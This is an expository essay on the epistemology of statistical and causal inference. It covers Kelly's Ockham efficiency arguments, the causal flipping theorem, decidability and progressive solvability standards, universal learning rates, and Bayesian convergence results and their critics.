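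Every convergent method that avoids cycles provably follows a version of Ockham's razor, which lets a method return an answer only if further data would refute that answer if it were false. Suppose a method breaks this rule and returns "not all ravens are black" after seeing ten black ravens. If all ravens are black, no data will ever refute this answer, so a convergent method must eventually switch to "all ravens are black". But a white raven could still appear after the switch, and the method would then have to go back to its first answer, completing a cycle. The same argument works for any answer that could be false without the data ever refuting it.

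Genin and Kelly also show that a method that never returns refuted answers avoids cycles exactly when it never replaces an answer with an incompatible one before the data have refuted the first. Philosophers who study belief revision had proposed stronger rules of this kind, but as requirements of rationality rather than as means of finding the truth.

When two answers are equally simple, an inquirer can avoid cycles without waiting for more evidence. In one of Kelly's examples, a device emits two kinds of particle, and the inquirer hears one rattling inside but can't see which kind it is. An inquirer who wrongly guesses the first kind makes one reversal but no cycle. Genin and Kelly have to count reversals as well to rule out the guess.

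Elliott Sober doubted in 2015 that this approach could handle theories that only make some data more probable than others. No sample strictly refutes such a theory, so a rule of returning the simplest answer the data allow would always return the same one. Kelly and Genin reply in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity* by restating the razor in terms of error. At every sample size, the chance of returning an answer more complex than the true one must be at most some small number α. If the coin is fair, for example, the chance of calling it biased must never exceed α.

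They prove that a method has to obey this version of the razor to avoid cycles of size α in its chances of giving each answer. Suppose a consistent method has a 20% chance of calling a fair coin biased after 100 tosses. Its chance of calling a very slightly biased coin biased will also be about 20% after 100 tosses. That chance will fall almost to zero as the number of tosses grows, then rise towards 100% only once there are enough tosses to detect the bias.

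Some reversals are unavoidable with random data too, as they are for some causal conclusions. Kelly illustrates this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score that rewards models for fitting the data and penalises extra parameters. BIC is used to decide which of two averages are zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. Its choice fluctuates at first, then it favours "both zero" at around 200 observations, "one is zero" by about 30,000, and "neither is zero" with millions. It passes through the answers from simplest to most complex, and no consistent method is guaranteed to take a more direct route.

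### Does efficiency give a reason to believe?

Some philosophers regard a preference for fewer retractions as merely practical, like a preference for theories that are easy to use. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson reply that a true belief is not knowledge if further true information could force the inquirer to give it up. On their view, an inquirer who still has more retractions ahead is further from knowledge.

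Kelly has another argument. Everyone agrees that it matters whether one can verify a hypothesis. Verifying a hypothesis means reaching the truth with at most one change of mind, from "no" to "yes" when one finds proof. So being one change of mind away from a state that matters also matters. By the same reasoning, so does being two changes away, and so on. The argument doesn't establish how much each change matters, and someone could accept every step and still hold that other goals matter far more.

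Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, grants that efficiency has something to do with truth but objects that it gives no confidence in what the simpler theory predicts. Fitzpatrick takes this point from Salmon, who made it against Karl Popper's view that scientists only test theories and never confirm them. People trust their lives to theories every time they board an aircraft. A rival theory could fit all past flights equally well but predict that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. If only simplicity favours the standard theory, a passenger needs simplicity to be a reason to expect a safe flight. The efficiency theorem implies only that someone who adopts the rival may have to change their mind once more than necessary.

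Fitzpatrick considers two replies Kelly could make. The first is that nobody has solved the problem of induction, so we should settle for efficiency. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has, but answers that an account of science that gives no confidence in any prediction leaves out what people most need from science. The second reply is that an efficient inquirer may use probabilities, and so have degrees of confidence, if this helps the inquirer converge. But these probabilities would be justified only as a means to long-run convergence, and would give no reason to expect tomorrow's predictions to be right.

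I find no answer to this in Kelly's argument, and there could hardly be one, because the argument is equally valid in worlds where the simpler theory fails tomorrow. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) nevertheless bases a notion of evidence on Kelly's standard: someone has inductive reason to believe a claim if believing it is part of a method that minimises changes of mind. Fitzpatrick's passenger could have a reason of this kind and still not know whether to board. Fitzpatrick, following Sober, suggests that simplicity may matter less in science than Kelly supposes, and that the support for the standard theory comes from background knowledge about aircraft. If so, efficiency could still explain why it is wise to start with simple theories when such knowledge is lacking.

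### What counts as one effect?

Nelson Goodman used an example to show that simplicity can depend on language, which is a problem for any argument from simplicity. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. It is "bleen" if the colours are the other way round. In these terms, "all emeralds are green" means that emeralds are grue if first observed before 2050 and bleen otherwise, which sounds more complicated than "all emeralds are grue". Salmon dealt with such words by restricting the predicates that a rule may use.

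Kelly needs no restriction, because in this approach simplicity depends on which answers the data could refute, whatever language they are stated in. Suppose the possibilities are that emeralds are always green, or that they are green up to some unknown date and blue afterwards. An inquirer who starts with "always green" retracts at most once. One who starts with a change in 2050 may have to retract twice, first switching to "always green" when emeralds stay green after 2050, and then giving that up when a blue one turns up in 2060. A speaker of the grue language would count the same retractions.

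But the verdict depends on which possibilities are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in some versions of the riddle the same analysis favours grue, even though every emerald seen so far is green. If the inquirer knows that emeralds turn blue in 2050, for example, but not whether they will later turn green again, then "All emeralds are grue" is the simplest answer. An inquirer who starts by conjecturing a change back to green at any later date risks an extra retraction.

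Background assumptions also determine what counts as a single effect. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson say that if particles always come in pairs, one right after the other, each pair should count as one effect, so an inquirer who has seen one particle should answer "two". Their definition of simplicity can't yet handle this, because it covers knowledge about which effects may occur together but not about their order or timing. They call for a more general theory.

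The choice of question also matters. Suppose the inquirer wants to know only whether the number of particles is even. By Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's definition, "even" is the simplest answer before any particle appears, because zero is even. Genin and Kelly's version of the razor forbids that answer. If there is exactly one particle, "even" is false, but no data will ever refute it, since another particle could always appear. Genin and Kelly conclude that the question is a bad one, because no convergent method can answer it without cycles, and that the inquirer should ask how many particles there are. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets have proved that any question solvable in the limit can be refined into a question that a method can answer without cycles. But then the inquirer gets no advice from the razor about the original question until she has replaced it.

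Kelly sees this dependence as an advantage. Computer scientists also measure efficiency relative to a problem. The dependence also explains why statisticians treat a sharp hypothesis such as "the coin is fair" as the default, since it is the simplest answer to the question of whether the coin is fair. But on this account simplicity is not a property of theories themselves, as one might have hoped.

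### Why the worst case?

An inquirer who knows something about how likely the possibilities are may not care about the worst case. Suppose that 99 out of 100 particle devices emit exactly two particles, both on the first day, and that the rest may emit any number at any time. One method answers "two" throughout the first day and counts after that. On the 99 devices it never retracts, while the counting method, which counts from the start, retracts twice. On the remaining device it makes at most one more retraction than the counting method. It therefore saves nearly two retractions per device on average, though the counting method is still better by the standard of the efficiency theorem.

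The razor also allows the inquirer to suspend judgement for a day and then count. That avoids the retractions too, but the inquirer goes a day without an answer that is 99% likely to be true. Fitzpatrick notes that Kelly does not claim the razor leads to fewer retractions on average.

Kelly replies that an argument from averages needs probabilities for the possible states, and that any choice of these already favours some theories over others. If a simple theory and a complex one get equal probability, each particular version of the complex theory gets much less than the simple theory. If all the particular versions get equal probability, the complex theory as a whole starts out far more probable than the simple one. The worst-case argument avoids this choice because every state counts alike. It is therefore strongest when an inquirer knows nothing about how often each possibility occurs,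 and least useful to someone who has seen a hundred such devices before.

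## Which guarantees lie between pointwise and uniform consistency?

An inquirer who counts particles may have to retract an answer, but each new count exceeds the last, whereas causal conclusions can go back and forth. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson proved in *Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* that for every consistent method of learning causal graphs from passive observation, there are states in which the method very probably returns one direction for an arrow at one sample size and the opposite direction at a larger one. Their causal flipping theorem covers linear models with normal errors and variables with finitely many values, even if Faithfulness is true. Robins and colleagues had already shown that no sample size makes such conclusions reliable.

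### An arrow that reverses

The diet variables show how a reversal can happen. Suppose that, in standardised units, a unit of eating raises exercise by 0.5 and directly raises weight by 0.6. A unit of exercise lowers weight by 0.29, and a unit of daylight raises exercise by 0.001. The correlation between exercise and weight is then 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.29, or 0.01, so the influences nearly cancel, but Faithfulness holds.

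Now apply the SGS algorithm, testing each correlation (adjusted for other variables where necessary) with the coin rule's margin. At each of these sample sizes, the algorithm returns the answer shown more than 95% of the time:

| Observations | What the tests detect | Direction of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | exercise and weight seem independent, but not among people who eat the same amount | exercise affects eating |
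| 1 million | exercise and weight are correlated | undetermined |
| 200 million | daylight is correlated with exercise but not with eating | eating affects exercise |

With 10,000 observations, the data look like graph B, in which exercise and weight both affect eating. With a million, all three variables are linked to each other, and their independences no longer determine the direction of any link. With 200 million, daylight and eating are independent but become dependent once we adjust for exercise, so both must be causes of exercise.

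The effect of eating on exercise is large throughout, yet an observational study can get its direction wrong. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson contrast this with a randomised trial, in which an inquirer can suspend judgement until a correlation becomes significant. If a large trial finds no significant correlation, any effect it missed is too small to matter.

### The chain of approximations

The proof of the theorem repeats the argument about a coin that is almost fair. One answer approximates another if every state that makes the first true has states arbitrarily close to it that make the second true. For example, "fair" approximates "biased". Suppose a question has a chain of answers, each approximating the next, and take any consistent method.

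In a state where the first answer is true, the method eventually returns that answer with a chance above, say, 99%. Returning it is an event, so its chance is also above 99% throughout a small ball of states around this one. Some states in the ball make the second answer true. In one of them, the method returns the second answer with a chance above 99% at some larger sample size, and the same holds in a smaller ball around that state, which we can choose to lie inside the first. Repeating this gives a state that makes the last answer true and lies inside all the balls, so there the method very probably returns each answer in turn. We can also make every sample size in the sequence as large as we like, so no amount of data guarantees that the reversals are over.

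Kelly and Mayo-Wilson apply this to causal graphs using a fact about linear normal models and variables with finitely many values. If one graph implies all the independences that a second graph does, and more, then every state faithful to the first has states faithful to the second arbitrarily close to it. So it is enough to find a sequence of graphs in which each graph implies only some of the independences implied by the one before, and the arrow between X and Y keeps changing direction.

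Such a sequence is easy to build if some variables are isolated, meaning they have no link to any other variable. We start with a graph in which X causes Y and link all the variables that are not isolated to one another. The graph now implies no independence among them, so we can redraw it with Y as a cause of X without changing the independences it implies. Then we make an isolated variable W a cause of X. Because W and Y have no link but both point into X, the independences now determine that Y causes X. With a second isolated variable, we can repeat these steps to reverse the arrow again.

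The number of reversals therefore depends on the number of variables. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson say in their abstract that a conclusion may flip any finite number of times, but their theorem guarantees k retractions only if k variables are isolated. With a fixed set of variables the chain must end, because each step adds at least one link and p variables have only p(p − 1)/2 pairs to link. Ten variables allow at most 45 steps. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call the limit "mainly a formal nicety", arguing that there are always unmeasured variables with no noticeable correlation to the measured ones. That is a fair reply if researchers keep adding variables, but it does not apply to a study with a fixed set.

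### Four algorithms on simulated data

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also simulated a linear normal model with fixed coefficients in which X causes Y. They ran four algorithms, PC, FCI, CPC and GES, on 100 samples at each of many sample sizes and recorded how often each returned the true arrow and how often the reversed one. FCI is a relative of PC that allows for hidden causes, and CPC is a cautious version of PC. GES searches for the best-scoring graph instead of testing independences.

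PC, FCI and CPC first favoured the true arrow, then the reversed one, then the true one again. GES dropped the true arrow but did not readily return the reversed one. It returned the reversed arrow after Kelly and Mayo-Wilson changed the effect of X on Y to 0.5, the effect of a background variable on X to 0.005, and an effect between two other background variables to −0.02501.

CPC and GES made about two full retractions, close to the fewest possible. PC and FCI made more, because their chance of returning the true arrow also rose briefly at around 10,000 observations. In PC, the brief rise came from a shortcut. PC tested whether X was independent of another variable given each of three others, and about a third of the time it found no significant dependence. It then assumed that the accepted independences were faithful to some graph and inferred that X causes Y, although the reverse direction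 fitted the data equally well and was equally simple. CPC avoids this mistake by making an extra check.

The spike is a problem for judging methods by retractions, because PC was right more often during it than the algorithms that waited. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson can reply that PC was right by luck, since the data favoured neither direction. Their simulations cover essentially one model, which they designed to produce reversals, so the results do not indicate how often reversals happen in practice.

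### Two standards that limit reversals

For linear normal models, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson recommend minimising reversals, since no consistent method can avoid them altogether. Genin and Mayo-Wilson have since looked for problems in which a method can do better. They define two standards, each with a number α, such as 5%, that the inquirer can set.

An α-decision procedure is a consistent method whose chance of returning a false answer is at most α in every state and at every sample size. Suspending judgement does not count as a false answer. A question is statistically decidable if it has such a procedure for every α above zero. An α-decision procedure with a small α can't flip, because flipping requires a high chance of a false answer at some sample size.

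An α-progressive method is a consistent method whose chance of returning the true answer never falls by more than α as the sample grows. It may still return false answers with high probability. A question is progressively solvable if it has such a method for every α above zero.

If a question has a uniformly consistent method, it is decidable. For any α > 0, there is a sample size N such that, at every sample size from N on, the method returns the true answer with probability at least 1 − α in every state. Suspending judgement before N and following the method from N on is an α-decision procedure.

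A decidable question is also progressively solvable, but not always by the decision procedure itself, which might return the true answer after 1,000 observations and go back to suspending judgement after 2,000. To fix this, we can build a new method from a procedure whose chance of a false answer is at most 1/4. Given n observations, the new method divides them into about √n batches of about √n each, applies the procedure to every batch, and returns an answer only if more than half of the batches give that answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that more than half of the batches give false answers is at most about e^(−√n/8). These bounds have a finite sum over all sample sizes, so if the new method suspends judgement for long enough at the start, its chance of ever returning a false answer is at most α.

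Finally, let the method repeat its last answer whenever it would otherwise suspend judgement. It can then abandon the true answer only by returning a false one later, and the chance of that is at most α. It is still consistent, because the batches grow without limit and most of them eventually give the true answer.

### Two coins

Neither implication can be reversed. Genin, in *Success Concepts for Causal Discovery*, a set of slides on the joint work with Mayo-Wilson, illustrates this with two coins, either of which may be biased. What an inquirer can achieve depends on what is known beforehand and on the question:

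| What the inquirer knows | Question | Strongest of the four guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one coin is biased, by at least 0.1 | Which one? | uniform consistency |
| Exactly one coin is biased | Which one? | α-decision procedures |
| At most one coin is biased | Neither, the first or the second? | α-progressive methods |
| Nothing | Is the number of biased coins even or odd? | consistency |

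In the first case, the inquirer can toss both coins equally often and name the one whose proportion of heads is further from 1/2. The answer can be wrong only if at least one proportion differs from that coin's true chance of heads by at least 0.05. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is below 5% after 880 tosses of each coin, whatever the true state.

In the second case there is no minimum bias, and no sample size is enough for every state, because when the bias is tiny, a state where the first coin is biased is almost indistinguishable from one where the second is. But the inquirer can apply the coin rule to each coin, name the one that the rule calls biased, and suspend judgement if the rule calls neither or both biased. The answer is false only if the rule calls the fair coin biased, which has a chance of at most 2/n² after n tosses. If the inquirer also suspends judgement for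 the first six tosses, the chance of a false answer is below 5% at every sample size. However, an answer may take a very long time. If the biased coin lands heads with chance 0.501, the inquirer will probably still have none after ten million tosses.

Waiting is no longer enough if both coins might be fair. As with a single coin, a consistent method that is likely to return "neither" when both are fair is also likely to return it when one has a tiny bias, so no consistent method can keep its chance of a false answer low.

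A method can still be progressive. Suppose an inquirer answers "neither" until 10,000 tosses of each coin, applies the coin rule to both at 10,000 tosses, a million, 100 million and so on, and keeps the same answer between these checks. If one check has even a 5% chance of detecting a bias, the next will almost certainly detect it, because the bias will then lie far outside the band. The chance that the inquirer gives the true answer therefore never falls by more than five percentage points.

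In the fourth case, suppose the coins' chances of heads are 0.51 and 0.5001. Both are biased, so the true answer is "even". With 10,000 tosses of each, the coin rule very probably detects neither bias, and the inquirer answers "even". With a million tosses, the rule detects only the first bias, and the answer becomes "odd". With ten billion, it detects both, and the answer is "even" again. Any consistent method must follow this pattern in some state because of the chain of approximations, in which states with no biased coin are close to states with one, and those are close to states with two.

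The difficulty here comes from the question. If the inquirer asks which coins are biased instead of whether their number is even, some method is progressive, even with no background knowledge. Genin gives a test that applies to independent samples under mild conditions on the kind of data. A question is decidable exactly when no state that makes one answer true lies in the closure of another answer. It is progressively solvable if its answers can be listed so that none contains a state in the closure of an earlier one. For two coins, "neither, only the first, only the second, both" is such a list. "Even" and "odd" cannot be listed this way, because each contains states in the closure of the other.

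The same holds for causal graphs. Genin proved in 2018 that the question of which graph is true is progressively solvable for linear normal models and for variables with finitely many values, if graphs that imply the same independences count as one answer. So as the sample grows, a method can keep its chance of returning the true graph from falling by much, while its chance of returning the true direction for a single arrow rises and falls.

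Both standards exclude some absurd consistent methods. A method that calls every coin biased for the first 10¹⁰⁰ tosses and then applies the coin rule isn't progressive, because for a slightly biased coin the method's chance of being right drops from one to almost zero at the switch. But a method that calls every coin fair for the first 10¹⁰⁰ tosses can be progressive, and one that suspends judgement for that many tosses can be an α-decision procedure where such a procedure exists.

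### Linear models without normal errors

The flipping theorem allows the errors to be normal. Shimizu and colleagues showed that if no error is normal and there are no hidden common causes, the data determine every arrow. In 2020 Genin and Mayo-Wilson strengthened this result by showing that if two variables have an arrow between them, its direction is statistically decidable, though not with uniform consistency. They also showed that the question of whether there is an arrow and, if so, which way it points is progressively solvable but not decidable. Neither result requires Faithfulness, but both assume a known upper limit, possibly very large, on the size of the effects.

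The reason is clearest with two variables. Let X = e₁ and Y = 0.5X + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent errors. To reverse the arrow, we would have to write X = bY + f, with f independent of Y. Substituting gives

f = (1 − 0.5b)e₁ − be₂

Y = 0.5e₁ + e₂

With normal errors of variance 1, f and Y are independent if b is 0.4, so a model with the arrow reversed fits exactly and the direction can't be learned from the data. If the errors are not normal, two weighted sums that share an error are always dependent. Since f and Y share at least one error for every b, no model with the arrow reversed fits exactly. A slight change to the distribution does not remove the dependence, so no sequence of models with the arrow from Y to X can approach this distribution. A method can therefore learn the direction with little risk of error.

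The presence of an arrow is a different matter, because a model without an arrow is the limit of models with weaker and weaker ones. A method can only assume that there is no arrow until there is enough evidence of one. This can take a lot of data, because the evidence is faint when the arrow is weak or the errors are nearly normal.

### Hidden causes

If hidden common causes are possible, the reversals return, and Faithfulness is needed even to make the direction identifiable. The question is then whether X influences Y, directly or indirectly, or Y influences X. Genin's *Statistical Undecidability in Linear, Non-Gaussian Causal Models* proves that this question is decidable in the limit but not statistically decidable.

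The proof is a pair of models. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent normal variables with the same variance, and U₁, U₂, W₁ and W₂ independent variables that are not normal. In the first model, X causes Y:

X = U₁ + Z₁ + Z₂

Y = X + U₂ + Z₁ − Z₂

In this model, the error of X is U₁ + Z₁ + Z₂ and the error of Y is U₂ + Z₁ − Z₂, and neither is normal. The model has no hidden common cause, because the sum and the difference of two independent normal variables with equal variance are independent.

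In the second model, Y causes X, and J₁ and U₂ are hidden causes of both:

Y = U₁ + 2J₁ + U₂

X = Y − J₁ − (1 − 1/m)U₂ + J₂

Here J₁ = Z₁ + W₁/m and J₂ = Z₂ + W₂/m, so neither is normal. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = U₁ + J₁ + J₂ + U₂/m. As m grows, X approaches U₁ + Z₁ + Z₂ and Y approaches U₁ + U₂ + 2Z₁, as in the first model. So if a method has a 95% chance of returning "X influences Y" in the first model at some sample size, it has nearly the same chance of doing so in the second when m is large enough. That answer is false in the second model, and the error matters in practice because an intervention that raises Y by one unit raises X by one unit in the second model but leaves it unchanged in the first.

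A consistent method still exists because only a change in the number of hidden variables can make the two directions hard to tell apart in this way. Genin shows that the directions are well separated among models that need the same number of hidden variables to account for the data. A method can also verify from the data that a given number of hidden variables is not enough. It can thus choose the number first and then the direction, though it may have to revise both.

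The pair of models suggests three ways to restore decidability. One could assume Strong Faithfulness, which rules out the second model because U₂'s effects on X, positive through Y and negative directly, nearly cancel. But Strong Faithfulness also excludes many ordinary models. One could assume that the errors are far from normal, but errors that sum many small influences are often close to normal. Finally, one could exclude errors with a normal component, meaning errors that are the sum of a normal variable and something independent of it.

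Genin and Mayo-Wilson took the third way in 2022. They assume Faithfulness, known limits on the number of hidden variables and the size of the effects, and that no weighted sum of the errors has a normal component. The direction of influence is then decidable again, and its presence and direction together are progressively solvable. Bounded errors satisfy the last condition, because a variable with a normal component can take arbitrarily large values. Body weight and exercise are bounded, so the assumption is easy to defend. But a bounded error can be so close to normal that no realistic sample would distinguish it from one with a normal component, in which case the inquirer would seldom be wrong but might never get an answer.

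### Learning from labelled examples

Computer scientists have a similar range of guarantees for classification, in which a rule learns to label new examples. Theorists fix a class of possible labellings, called concepts, and in the simplest setting assume that one of them is correct. If the examples come from an ordinary space, every class has a rule whose expected error approaches zero for every concept and every distribution of examples, which corresponds to pointwise consistency. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that some rules are consistent even without assuming that a concept in the class is correct. Learning theorists call this universal consistency.

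Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning corresponds to uniform consistency, because one sample size must be enough for every concept in the class and every distribution. This is possible exactly when the class has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. If the dimension is d, the best guaranteed error after n examples is proportional to d/n.

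Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, give a class that fails this test but is easy to learn. The cells are divided into separate blocks, where the k-th block has k cells, and the positive cells all lie in one block. If that block has a million equally likely cells labelled by coin tosses, 1,000 examples leave at least 99.9% of the cells unseen, and a rule can only guess their labels. For any sample size, some block is so large that every rule does badly on some labelling of it. But a rule that calls a cell positive only after seeing it labelled positive errs only on the positive cells it hasn't seen, and there are finitely many of these. A cell with probability q remains unseen after n examples with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the expected error falls exponentially for every fixed distribution.

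Nonuniform learning, which Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai introduced in 1994, lies between these two guarantees. The sample size may depend on the true concept but not on the distribution of the examples. Benedek and Itai proved that a class can be learned in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension. The class of blocks is such a union because one can list all its concepts.

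As in pointwise consistency, Bousquet and colleagues let the constants in the error bound depend on both the concept and the distribution, but they also ask how fast the error must eventually fall. Apart from trivially small classes, the best rate is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Some classes are learnable exponentially fast but don't meet Benedek and Itai's standard, and some classes that do meet it can have arbitrarily slow rates.

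Which rate applies depends on a game in which an opponent presents examples one at a time, the learner predicts each label, and the opponent then reveals any label that, together with the earlier ones, fits some concept in the class. The best rate is exponential exactly when the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes, even if there is no fixed limit on how many.

Suppose each example is a number, labeled by whether it reaches an unknown threshold. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can always pick a number inside the interval of thresholds still possible and contradict the learner's prediction, so the learner never stops making mistakes, and the best rate is 1/n. If the examples are positive whole numbers, the learner can predict "below the threshold" until the opponent contradicts it, after which only finitely many thresholds remain. That first contradiction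 can come at any number, however large, so the number of mistakes is always finite but has no fixed limit, and the rate is exponential. In another version of the game, the opponent presents larger and larger groups of examples, and the learner must rule out one pattern of labels for a group. If the opponent can prevent this forever, learning may be arbitrarily slow.

The choice of rule matters more here than in PAC learning, where any rule that picks a concept fitting all the examples is good enough. Bousquet and colleagues show that for some classes with an exponential rate, such a rule can learn arbitrarily slowly. Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to cases where no concept fits perfectly. For infinite classes, the same two games determine which of the extended theory's rates applies.

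A rate of this kind limits only the eventual shape of the error curve. A rule that guesses at random for the first 10¹⁰⁰ examples and then learns exponentially fast still has an exponential rate, with an enormous constant. An α-decision procedure may also take that long to give an answer, but unlike the guessing rule, it probably won't give a false one in the meantime.

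## Do Bayesian learners need a standard of convergence?

A Bayesian learner returns probabilities instead of answers. It starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the possible states, and after each observation it conditions on the data to get a posterior. To learn whether a coin is fair, for example, it could start with a prior that gives probability 1/2 to "fair" and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the posterior probability of "fair" is about 89%. With 60 heads it is about 52%, and with 70 heads about 0.2%.

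A Bayesian learner may seem to need no standard of convergence, because the laws of probability already make the learner certain that it will reach the truth.

### Certain of success

Joseph Doob proved the basic result on Bayesian convergence in 1949. Suppose the true state is drawn at random from the learner's own prior, and the data are then generated from that state. If an infinite record of the data would reveal the state, then with probability one the posterior probability of every region around it, however small, approaches one.

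The proof for "fair" starts from the fact that the learner can't expect the next toss to change the probability of "fair" on average, since a learner who expected a change would already have made it. Such a sequence of probabilities is called a martingale, and a martingale that stays between zero and one converges with probability one. Here it converges to the probability of "fair" given all the tosses. By the law of large numbers, the infinite record determines the chance of heads, so this limit is one if the coin is fair and zero if it isn't. In the diet example, two causal graphs give the data the same distribution, so even an infinite record doesn't determine the graph, and the probability of graph A may converge to a value between zero and one.

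Doob's guarantee holds with probability one according to the prior, but not necessarily in every possible state. A learner who spreads probability evenly over all chances of heads from 0 to 1 gives probability zero to the coin being exactly fair, and conditioning can never raise it. After a million tosses with 500,000 heads, this learner is about 95% sure that the chance of heads is within 0.001 of 1/2, but still gives "fair" probability zero. If the coin is fair, the learner will always be wrong about that. Doob's theorem still holds, because the prior gave fair coins probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) mentions the extreme case of a prior that puts all its probability on one state and converges to the truth only in that state.

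David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that learners with different priors often come to agree. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains the condition that the theorem needs. If Ann gives probability zero to everything that Bob does, she is certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink to zero as they see the same data. Suppose Ann has the even prior and Bob has the prior that gives "fair" probability 1/2. Ann meets the condition and is certain that they will agree, but Bob is not. If the coin is fair, their predictions for the next toss will converge, but Bob will become almost certain that the proportion of heads tends to exactly 1/2, while Ann will always give this probability zero. Two learners can also agree perfectly and both be wrong, for example if they both rule out fair coins and the coin is fair.

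### Priors that lead away from the truth

For estimating a chance, rather than deciding whether it is exactly 1/2, a simple condition on the prior is enough for convergence. David Freedman proved in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case* (1963) that when an observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior concentrates around the true chances if and only if the prior gives positive probability to every region around them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, this condition is not enough.

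Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, describe one of Freedman's examples. Each observation is a positive whole number, and the true distribution is that of the number of tosses needed to get the first heads from a coin that lands heads with probability 1/4. Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every region around this distribution, but whose posterior converges, with probability one, to the distribution for a coin that lands heads with probability 3/4.

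A simpler prior has the same defect. It gives almost all its probability to the 3/4 coin and the rest to truncated copies of the true distribution, where copy N leaves out all numbers above N and scales up the others. Copy 1 has probability 10⁻¹⁰, copy 2 has 10⁻¹⁰⁰, copy 3 has 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and so on. The copies come arbitrarily close to the truth, so every region around it has positive probability. After 1,000 observations, the largest number seen is typically about 25, which rules out every copy below copy 25. The data are about 10⁹⁵⁰ times more probable under the true distribution than under the 3/4 coin, but the surviving copies started with a probability of roughly one in 10 to the power 10²⁵, so the learner remains almost certain of the 3/4 coin. More data don't help, because larger numbers keep turning up and ruling out copies, and the prior probability of the surviving copies falls faster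 than the evidence for them grows.

Freedman traced the trouble to rare large outcomes. A finite sample contains only finitely many of the possible numbers, but the learner has to draw conclusions about all of them, and strong prior beliefs about the unobserved numbers can determine those conclusions.

Such failures are typical in the topological sense. Freedman proved in 1965 that the pairs of a prior and a true distribution for which the posterior converges to the truth form a meagre set. So for a typical prior, the posterior converges to the truth only on a meagre set of distributions, even though the prior gives that set probability one. A set can have probability one and still be meagre because probability and topology measure size differently, as with Cover's method for rational chances. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) concludes only that Doob's theorem may be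 all a Bayesian requires, but that a frequentist has to be more selective about priors.

Some priors do work for this problem. A learner can build one by breaking a random share off a stick of length 1 and using the length of that piece as the probability of the number 1, then breaking a random share off the remainder for the number 2, and so on. If each share is equally likely to be any fraction of what is left, the posterior converges to the true distribution, whatever it is. The learner can also hold any opinion about the probabilities of the first million numbers and use this method only for the rest.

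Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman answered with a problem for which statisticians had seriously proposed priors. A learner repeatedly measures a quantity, with errors that are symmetric around zero but whose distribution is otherwise unknown. The learner uses a standard prior for that distribution, the Dirichlet, and centres it on the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but makes very large errors much more common.

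Suppose almost all the errors are close to either +1.25 or −1.25. The posterior then behaves much as if the errors really followed the Cauchy distribution. A Cauchy curve fits these data best if its centre is about 0.75 above or below the true value, close to one cluster of measurements, with the other cluster treated as large errors. With a large sample, the Bayesian estimate is therefore about 0.75 too high half the time and 0.75 too low the other half. The plain average of the measurements, by contrast, converges to the truth.

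### Belot's charge

Belot (2013) objects to Bayesian learners' certainty that they will converge to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* considers learners who see an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and ask whether it contains only finitely many 1s. This question has the same form as whether only finitely many ravens are nonblack, which no method can decide in the limit.

Suppose a learner gives probability 1/2 to the digits being tosses of a fair coin forever, and 1/2 to their being fair tosses up to some point and zeros from then on. In the second case, the switch comes after k digits with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. With this prior, the probability of finitely many ones exceeds 1/2 exactly when an unbroken run of zeros at the end makes up more than half the record. The learner converges to the truth with probability one, because if the digits switch to zeros, the final run will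 eventually fill more than half the record, and if the tosses continue forever, runs that long will eventually stop occurring.

In one sequence, the 1s are at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Just before position 1,000, the learner is almost certain that there will be no more 1s. One digit later, the learner is almost certain that there will be more. The same reversal happens at every power of ten, so the learner never settles on an answer. But the prior gave this sequence probability zero.

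Sequences like this are topologically typical. In the game where two players take turns extending a record, the second player can always add enough zeros to persuade the learner that the 1s have stopped, and then add a 1. Belot proves the same for any prior under which further data could still change the learner's answer after any finite record. A prior without this property can have a smaller set of failures, but every prior fails on infinitely many sequences and assigns the set of those sequences probability zero.

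Every method fails on such a question, so Belot doesn't blame Bayesians for failing. He objects that Bayesianism forbids modesty. A learner who has studied the problem might reasonably think there is some chance of being fooled forever, but no prior allows for that chance. These failures can't be dismissed as sceptical fantasies like the hidden raven, because here the data eventually refute every false hypothesis about what the sequence is.

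### Modesty and its price

Simon Huttegger replied in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that the concern mostly disappears if we read the theorem as a claim about learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Any question about observations would be settled once all of them had been made, so Huttegger sees the expectation of convergence as a minimal requirement on learning from experience. In later work, including an LSE talk, Huttegger allowed infinitely small probabilities, which distinguish between hypotheses that ordinary probabilities do not. A learner with such probabilities expects to converge to the truth only about hypotheses that finite data can approximate.

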